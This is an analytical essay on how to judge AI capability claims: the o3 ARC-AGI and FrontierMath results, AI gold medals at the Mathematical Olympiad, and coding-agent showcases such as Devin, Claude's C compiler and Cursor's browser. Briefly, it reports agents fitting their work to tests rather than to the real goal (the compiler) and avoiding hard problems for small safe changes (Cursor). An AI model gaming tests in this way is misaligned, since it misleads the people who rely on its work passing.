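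For much of the work people now give to AI agents, such as writing a business plan or redesigning a program, even experts may disagree about which of two results is better. A contest like CASP for this work would also have to pay people to set new tasks and mark the results each time. CASP could use protein structures that structural biologists were already determining for their own research.

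## The o3 benchmark results of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a language model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 25.2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Like CASP, the ARC-AGI test used unpublished problems supplied by outsiders. OpenAI ran the FrontierMath test itself, on a benchmark it had paid for. Some admirers concluded that o3 was already artificial general intelligence (AGI), or close to it. Definitions of AGI vary, but most people mean a system that can do almost any mental work a person can.

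### What ARC-AGI measures

François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, released ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, someone who learns to play chess well in fifty games is more intelligent than someone with the same starting knowledge who needs fifty thousand. Both would score the same on a test of chess skill, and a developer can always raise a system's skill by giving it more practice. Chollet therefore gave each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples of it. The puzzles rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting, so specialist knowledge is little help.

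In one public puzzle, the solver sees several pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green squares on a black background. The second is the same, except that any black squares completely enclosed by green ones are yellow. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce the second, with every square the right colour. A language model receives the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour.

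Critics doubt that such puzzles measure anything general. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht calls ARC-AGI "so specific and weird", and José Hernández-Orallo, also a computer scientist, suggests that it may only test image recognition. That objection is weaker for o3, because the version tested accepted only text. The article adds that a model with enough computing power could generate every possible answer and pick the best. This can't be literally true, because a ten-by-ten grid can be filled with ten colours in 10^100 ways. But a program can try many rules on the examples and keep those that fit, and such searches had solved up to half of the puzzles years before o3.

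The size of o3's jump therefore depends on the comparison, as it did for AlphaFold. OpenAI's general models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Programs built for the puzzles scored much higher. According to ARC Prize (2024), the non-profit that runs the benchmark, the best score in its annual contest rose from 33% to 55.5% that year.

### What OpenAI showed and what it kept back

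ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings that OpenAI chose. Chollet's report for ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives these results. The token counts and costs are for the 100 private puzzles.

| Setting | Tries per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score on 100 private puzzles | Score on 400 public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
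| Higher compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

At both settings o3 used about 56,000 tokens per try, so the higher score came from more tries, not longer reasoning on each. o3 had to settle on an answer without knowing which of its tries was right, so this was not pass@k. But someone limited to six tries per puzzle would not have had the system that scored 87.5%. With just 100 private puzzles, luck could also have moved either score by several points.

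ARC Prize later estimated the costs in the table from the price of a related model. When the results were announced, OpenAI withheld the cost of the higher setting. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the lower setting had cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the higher setting used roughly 172 times as much computing. From these figures, readers could work out that the higher setting cost nearly $3,000 a puzzle.

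OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since those puzzles exist for training and the scored ones were different. But it made the comparison with GPT-4o less even, and it matters because the test is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped.

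OpenAI did not release o3 that day, explain how it worked or describe the rest of its training data. Chollet could only speculate that o3 searched through many possible lines of written reasoning and used a second model to judge which were promising.

### Six questions for an AI claim

Five years earlier, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, the critics who later tested GPT-3, had written *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, an essay adapted from their book *Rebooting AI*. Its main example is a Microsoft program that newspapers said could read better than people, though the test only required it to find answers spelled out in the text. All six questions apply to the o3 announcement.

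| Question | Answer in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| What did the system actually do? | It solved grid puzzles, and mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers |
| How general is the result? | OpenAI showed almost nothing outside those areas |
| Can people try their own examples? | No |
| If it is better than humans, which humans, and by how much? | On the puzzles it approached ordinary people, at a much higher cost |
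| How far does this success go towards genuine AI? | Disputed, though Chollet and Marcus agreed that it did not amount to AGI |
| How robust is the system? | Unknown, because only one outside group had tested it, on one kind of task |

The fourth answer depends on the setting. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. By the later estimates, o3 cost about five times that at the lower setting and about 900 times that at the higher one.

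The day after the launch, Marcus called it a "carefully curated demo" in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He wrote that OpenAI had chosen what to highlight and that he had seen no evidence that o3 could work reliably on open-ended problems. In mathematics and coding, he argued, developers can generate huge numbers of practice problems in advance, and success there may not carry over to areas where they can't. He also recalled earlier OpenAI demonstrations, such as one with a Rubik's Cube in 2019, that had never led to anything the public could try.

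This was a fair description of the launch as a whole, but Marcus acknowledged that the ARC-AGI test was arguably an exception. OpenAI had not picked the private puzzles, and ARC Prize published o3's failures on the public ones as well as its successes. Marcus also argued that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems. This was his weakest argument, because a company may choose a name for many reasons.

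Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" because it could adapt to tasks it had not met before, which he thought GPT-4 could not have done with any amount of extra computing. But he did not think o3 was AGI. Even at the higher compute setting, it had failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy. He expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, while a smart person would still score over 95%. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

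### Who owned the mathematics problems

The FrontierMath score looked at least as remarkable. The best earlier result was 2.0%, and the problems can take professional mathematicians hours. Epoch AI, the research institute which built the benchmark, disclosed OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement but did not say at the time what OpenAI had received in return.

Epoch AI explained OpenAI's role in the benchmark in January 2025, after contributors complained. Its post *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch was still preparing another 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch's contract had barred it from publicly naming OpenAI as its sponsor without OpenAI's permission. The Decoder cites a claim that the more than 60 mathematicians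 who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement, and reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, which it had verbally agreed not to do. But FrontierMath was not a held-out test for OpenAI, and outsiders had to take the company's word for how it had used the material. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, such as by using it to choose which version of a model to announce.

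### What the released model could do

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch promptly tested it. The model scored about 10%, well below the 25% OpenAI had reported in December (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or different problems, since OpenAI's figure may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch had used 290. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score, so 25% was probably an upper bound. A score of 10% was still five times the previous record, though much less startling than 25%.

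ARC-AGI scores fell too. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December. It had less computing power, and OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and had not trained it directly on the puzzles. Because several things changed at once, the drop does not measure how much the earlier training on ARC puzzles had contributed to the December scores.

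At the high setting, the released model returned answers to 37 of the 100 private puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right. ARC Prize refused to rank this result because o3 tended to finish the easier puzzles first. A company seeking a good headline could have truthfully quoted the 82%, but the score is about 30% if the missing answers count as wrong.

On ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but combines several rules in a puzzle, neither ranked setting of o3 reached 3%. A breakthrough has to hold up on new tasks, and in the spring of 2025 o3's earlier result seemed not to have done so.

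### The later versions of ARC-AGI

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle, using Poetiq's software to check and revise its answers. The best entry in the annual contest, which limits computing power, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a year later the winning score was 91.25% and four teams had passed 85%.

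The contest entries are more informative because they must run on modest hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours, using an openly available Chinese model and four mid-range graphics processors. Separate agents write small programs that turn an input grid into its output grid, test them on the examples and pass them to another agent for revision. Frieder attributes the score to the combined effect of many such design choices.

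There is reason to read these scores cautiously, because a system that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles may solve new ones without being good at unfamiliar tasks in general. While checking Gemini 3, ARC Prize saw it use the benchmark's correct colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned ARC or colours in the prompt. Puzzles of this type were evidently common in its training data. ARC Prize believed this exposure was helping models but could not tell by how much.

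The other reason is that a small, specialized system can also do well on the benchmark. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on the first ARC-AGI and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It did about as well as the released o3 on the first and better on the second, but it can only solve grid puzzles. A high ARC-AGI score on its own is therefore weak evidence of general ability. It is stronger evidence for a model like o3, which was not built for the puzzles and could also write programs and do mathematics.

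ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted moves, and must experiment to learn what the moves do and what counts as winning. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number a person needs on a first attempt. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of correct answers, since it measures how efficiently the player learns. The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

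### How the first judgements held up

Chollet's judgement has held up best. Models that reason in writing before answering were a major advance, and they later solved the harder puzzles that the released o3 could not solve. He was also right that costs would fall quickly and that o3 was not AGI. His forecast for ARC-AGI-2 was in the right direction, though his limit of "under 30%" was far above the model's actual score of under 3%.

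Marcus was right to warn people against relying on a system they couldn't try. OpenAI never released the model that scored 87.5%, and the version it did release was clearly weaker. But he underestimated how likely the same method was to improve rapidly, and his doubts about the economics were soon out of date. He thought o3 would not match science graduates even if its price fell a thousandfold. Within a year, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving harder puzzles for about two dollars each.

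The people who concluded that o3 was AGI made the most obvious mistake. They treated one good test result as evidence that the model could do almost every kind of mental work, although the test's author had told them not to.

### GPT-6 Astra and general intelligence

People had much the same argument when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath.

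This time ARC Prize published two scores at once. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports 62.7% with its standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with one that preserved Astra's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored with the standard harness. Two similar settings had also raised that model's score, as OpenAI reported in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

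The fair comparison between the models is 7.8% with 62.7%, still a very large gain in a few months. The higher score is a legitimate measure of what Astra can do, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's tests.

Marcus reacted more warmly than he had in 2024. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that Astra was probably a real advance and was pleased that it wrote down explicit rules for how each game worked. He still wanted to know how robust this ability was, expected many failures on open-ended tasks, and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt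 optimisation. For ARC-AGI-3 the known difference was memory, but it was reasonable to question how far such scores carry over to ordinary use.

The two sides also used different definitions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Near-perfect play in one family of games cannot establish that, and ARC Prize did not claim it did. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), refers instead to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Results on a broad range of paid work would be the obvious evidence for that. OpenAI has its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) found that the company had reported no GDPval result for Astra.

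Chollet's 2024 criterion is also becoming harder to apply. General models took about five years to come near human scores on the first ARC-AGI, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 if the better harness counts. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will require systems to come up with new ideas. Many people find that hard too, so a low score may no longer show that a task is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

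## AI gold medals at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) set six new problems every year and keep them secret until the exam. Unlike most of the FrontierMath problems, they do not belong to an AI company. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal.

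### How the models took the exam

IMO contestants are under 20 and mostly still at school. They work alone with pen and paper on three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Graders give each written proof up to seven points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns one point at most. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points. Marcus and Davis (2025) note in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 26 of the 630 contestants scored above 35 and that only six fully solved problem 6, which neither company's model solved.

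In 2024, DeepMind had scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, with two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the programs took two to three days. The 2025 models worked from the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects the companies' statements. OpenAI used an experimental model that it did not plan to release for several months. Alexander Wei, who led the work, wrote that the model had two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. OpenAI chose the markers and announced the result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony.

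DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think and kept to the same time limit. IMO graders marked its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35. DeepMind waited until the Monday to announce it, as the organisers had asked.

Some graders still objected to the word "official". In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer grader, writes that consulting a few individual graders is very different from putting proofs through the full marking process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* (2025) describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking graders to mark proofs on the spot. When graders mark a contestant's work, they use confidential marking schemes, hear from the team's leader and consult one another to keep the marks consistent. Neither writer names a company, and Dolinar's statement is good evidence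 that the organisers accepted DeepMind's score. But Dolinar also said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped.

### What forecasters had expected

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 2.3% and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. A 2.3% event happens about once in 43 cases, so one miss does not prove that the superforecasters reasoned badly, but the specialists' figure was almost four times as high. In 2021, Wei predicted that by July 2025 AI would score only 30% on MATH, a set of much easier competition problems, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

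Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, had bet on whether an AI would reach gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

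Christiano thought the hardest problems, especially those that fit no standard method, would be very difficult for machines. He gave gold a higher probability because it depends partly on luck. Some problems that are hard for people can be solved by long mechanical calculation, and over four years one exam might contain several of them. Yudkowsky generally thought the future was hard to predict, and he spent less time on his estimate.

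Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their credibility on whether an AI would win gold, which Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. If one did, an observer who had trusted them equally might trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. One commenter thought doubling was far too strong for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

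Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as happened. He accepted in 2025 that he had lost the bet on gold.

The event Christiano gave a 4% chance never occurred, but only because he had defined it carefully. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, which very few contestants did. But Christiano's rule replaced problem 6 with problem 3 whenever problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), as they were in 2024. AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3.

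In 2022, a former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition told Christiano that his two probabilities were too close together. The contestant gave the example of the 2015 exam, where a program built for such problems might score 35 points but would have no chance on problem 6, a combinatorics question. In 2025, AI systems did score 35 points without solving problem 6, but they were general language models.

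### Deciding in advance what would be informative

Shortly before the 2025 exam, Epoch AI (2025) published a post about what each possible result would mean. It argued that medal colour was a poor measure, because the gold threshold depends on which problems are hard for people, and different problems are hard for AI systems. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved problem 6 by applying the given condition repeatedly until it had covered every case. The organisers' guide for graders contained seven solutions, none of which resembled AlphaProof's. Epoch doubted that this approach would make much progress on most interesting mathematics.

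| Possible result | What Epoch thought it would show | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | Possibly nothing new, if long calculation is enough | 70% |
| AlphaProof solves problems that need creativity | A new ability | 5% |
| A language model solves three problems | Steady improvement at writing proofs | 60% |
| A language model gives a creative solution, or solves problem 3 or 6 | At least a leap in writing proofs, and far more if creative | 5% |

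DeepMind entered a language model instead of AlphaProof, so nobody could check the first two forecasts directly. Both language models solved problem 3, so the fourth event did happen. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that neither model had shown a new ability.

The follow-up relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who uses a scale that goes up to 50. He rated the five problems the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US competition that spring, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 exam therefore had no problems in the range that would have been most informative. Problem 3 is usually one of the two hardest, but in 2025 the obvious approach of substituting prime numbers into the condition worked.

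Epoch's criteria were useful because they stopped a gold medal from counting automatically as a breakthrough. Applying them still took judgement, since someone had to read the proofs and decide whether they were creative, and readers did not always agree. For problem 1, Epoch found that both models had used paragraphs of algebra where a person could see in one step that removing a line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. A commenter on the coordinator's post, who had competed in similar contests, thought OpenAI's proof took a very human approach and Google's a less intuitive but neater one.

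The follow-up's title, "We didn't learn much", is also too strong for its findings. Each model submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps, even though no program could automatically check proofs written in ordinary language. Epoch considered this reliability a real accomplishment. Wei added that OpenAI's model submitted nothing for problem 6 because it recognised that it had no correct solution. Epoch found this plausible. If true, it matters to mathematicians, who would otherwise have to search every confident proof for a hidden mistake.

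### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, responded with a thought experiment in which a team leader changes the exam for six students. The leader could give them days for each question, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, software and the internet. The leader could also let them work together or point them towards promising methods. Finally, the leader could hand in only the best of their six solutions to each problem, or withdraw the team without telling anyone if it did badly. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might now reliably win gold.

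Selection alone can have this effect. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of solving each of five problems. Working alone, the student will solve all five about 3% of the time. If six such students attempt every problem independently, and the leader can always recognise a correct proof, the team will solve all five about 92% of the time.

Tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, suggest that results in 2025 depended heavily on testing conditions. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had the model write 32 candidate solutions for each attempt and choose among them. It still averaged only about 13 points on the exam, too few for a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that the model, when run through a multi-step procedure, solved the same five problems as the gold-medal systems. For two of those problems, they added a hint, such as to proceed by induction.

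Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another, or with contestants, unless someone other than the competing teams controls the test. He would not comment on any result that a company reported about itself without disclosing its methods before the competition. He added that he was not criticising any single result. The companies did disclose some of the conditions afterwards:

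| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Several attempts at once | Not stated | Yes, combined into a final answer |
| Help in the instructions | None reported | Solutions to other problems and general advice on IMO questions |
| Computing power | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marking | Former medallists chosen by OpenAI | IMO graders |

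Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought they mattered mainly for comparing models with similar abilities. He argued that almost all high-school students would still score zero with extra time, teammates and a leader to choose their best work. This is a good argument against the view that the conditions explain the whole result. It also seems reasonable to let an AI system work on several attempts in parallel, since it can do the same in ordinary use, although the cost then becomes part of the result.

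The circumstances ruled out some kinds of trickery. The problems were only days old, so the models could not have memorised their solutions, though a similar problem might have been in their training data. Both companies published their proofs, which made generous marking hard to hide. The commenter who compared the proofs of problem 1 also checked problems 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them. But readers cannot tell from a correct proof how many failed attempts came before it or whether a person gave advice. There is no evidence that anyone at either company gave advice, and a hidden trick is less likely because two rival companies reached the same score.

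Tao's demand for advance disclosure addresses selective reporting, which published proofs cannot prevent. The IMO publishes contestants' marks even when they score zero, as the coordinator noted in the post. But a company whose model failed in 2025 could have said nothing, so the public could not know how many companies had tried.

### Full marks in 2026

The next Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026, had somewhat clearer rules for AI. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies had a limited time to submit solutions and received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company also called RedNote, said the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and the organisers graded the solutions. Its model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42 out of 42. Huawei reported the same score for its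 system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

The organisers controlled when the companies saw the problems and who marked the answers, which was closer to what Tao had asked for. The rules, as Xiaohongshu described them, did not limit computing power or the number of drafts a model could write before submitting one. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest of Xiaohongshu's three new models and that the company planned to release it openly, which would let outsiders test it on other problems.

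Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He said all four scored the full 42 points. A private test is weaker evidence than official marking, but this one fits with the other results. If six systems can get full marks, the exam can no longer show which of the top systems is better.

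### How the cautious readings turned out

Many mathematicians warned in 2025 against reading too much into the medals. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that research problems can take nine years to solve, not nine hours. In her experience, chatbots were usually right on standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of her field. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

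Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the gold medals "obviously immensely impressive" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He then asked whether they put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He thought AI would have trouble with long-term planning, staying consistent over long pieces of work, and a lack of training data and clear rewards. He added that some or all of these obstacles might be overcome soon, or might have been already.

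An AI proved the Riemann hypothesis sixteen months later, in November 2026. Litt's remark was still a fair judgement of the evidence he had, since five correct answers to school competition problems were a poor basis for predicting that proof. But anyone who took the remark to mean that such a proof was many years away was badly wrong. Litt gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his remark as a forecast.

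Marcus and Davis went further, dismissing as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They pointed out that an AI system had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996. Schmidt's deadline was probably some months too early, but his forecast was much closer to what happened than theirs. They had a better case when they said that the companies had given outsiders little reason to believe the new methods would work beyond the IMO, though this didn't show that the methods would fail there.

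Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, thought in July 2025 that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. He had an incentive to say so, but his forecast has held up better than the sceptics'. He also had better evidence, because he could test the unreleased model on other problems, while Litt, Riehl and Davis had only the published proofs and the companies' descriptions.

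## Coding agents in showcase projects and in measured work

Outsiders can often run the code an AI system has written, though they could not run the models that won Olympiad gold in 2025. A *coding agent* can edit files, run programs and respond to errors. Companies have shown such agents doing a freelance job, writing a compiler and building a web browser. Researchers have also measured agents on ordinary software work, and the results have mostly been less impressive.

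### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* said that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and a video showed it doing one. The client wanted instructions for running existing AI models on an Amazon cloud server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention the instructions, and told it to figure out the rest.

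TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reports that Carl Brown, a veteran developer with a YouTube channel, objected that Devin had not done the advertised job in its demonstration video. Devin found and fixed an error, but in a file it had created itself. Brown took about 30 minutes to do what the client had asked for, while Devin had spent many hours on its version. The video was evidence of some ability, since Devin had really written and run code, but viewers thought they were watching a different task.

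Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe a fairer test in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Their team at Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks from the team's own work and recorded three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. Devin spent over a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service does not support. On another task, a team member worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature by hand in about 90 minutes. The team found no way to predict which tasks would succeed.

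Devin succeeded at the first two tasks the team tried, but at only one of the other 18. If the three successes had been spread at random over the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two both succeeding would have been less than 2%. So the team had probably begun with easier tasks, as people often do with a new tool. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a perfect record, even though no one had tried to mislead them.

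Cognition had also published a benchmark score, which was more useful than the video. Devin had solved 13.86% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-benchVerified, and it succeeded on 15% of Answer.AI's 20 tasks. The close match is partly luck, since the sample was small and the tasks were of a different kind, but anyone who had relied on the benchmark score would have had roughly the right expectations.

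An engineer at Liquid AI had similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024), where Devin fully completed one of ten tasks and partly completed another, for $212. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer compared using Devin to having three to five interns and was paying for it on personal projects, although it still failed when a task became slightly more complex. Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* reports that the share of Devin's changes that developers accepted doubled within a year. This is the company's own figure, but it fits the engineer's change of mind.

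### A compiler for $20,000

Anthropic's February 2026 showcase was much more ambitious. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

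Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, left the compiler's code to the agents but worked hard on the tests that guided them. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same bug in compiling Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini then had a script compile most of Linux with GCC, the standard free compiler, and the remaining files with Claude's compiler. If the result did not run, the problem was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and by changing which files those were, he could give each agent a different bug to fix. This method requires a finished, reliable version of the same product to check against, which few software projects have.

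Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. It needed GCC for one stage of booting Linux on common PC processors, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke features that already worked.

Outsiders quickly found more problems. On some fresh installations, the compiler could not handle the "Hello world" example in its own instructions because it looked for standard files in the wrong place. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an engineer reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files in a standard Linux configuration without an error, but that linking them into one program failed with 40,784 errors. Carlini had used GCC's tools for the later steps in his demonstration video, which may explain why his version ran.

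The same engineer used both compilers to build SQLite, a widely used database program. The version built with Claude's compiler gave correct answers in every test, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run 42 operations that GCC's unoptimised version finished in 10.3 seconds. It was 737 times slower overall, but a single query took up about 98% of its running time. On the other 41 operations, it was around ten times slower.

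The engineer blames the slow query on inefficient code that runs about a billion times. This can't be the whole explanation, because code that is ten times slower at each step is still only ten times slower after a billion steps. GCC's version also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, too quickly to have taken a billion steps. More likely, a hidden fault made SQLite use a far worse method that still led to the right answer, so the fault wouldn't be caught by a test that checks only answers.

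Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code itself in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls the compiler a milestone and compares it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He saw nothing new in the design, and he thought several choices served the tests rather than C programs in general. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner was sure that Claude's training data included the code of LLVM and GCC. Claude therefore wrote the compiler "from scratch" without having to work out how to build one, though human compiler writers also study earlier compilers.

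Anthropic published the code and its full history, and outsiders confirmed the central result, that it was a real compiler that could process very large programs. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project, and the compiler from Opus 4.5, the previous version, could not compile any large real program. The gain was therefore large, at least on a task with a precise specification and excellent tests.

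### A browser with a million lines of code

A month before, the coding company Cursor had used hundreds of agents at a time to build a web browser. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had equal status in a first attempt, which failed because they avoided the hard problems and made small, safe changes. He then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried out the tasks. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. The agents ran for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew more than 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*.

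Two days after Lin's article, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The developer also checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026). Cursor had published a video and a link to the code, but no build instructions and no version that it said would work.

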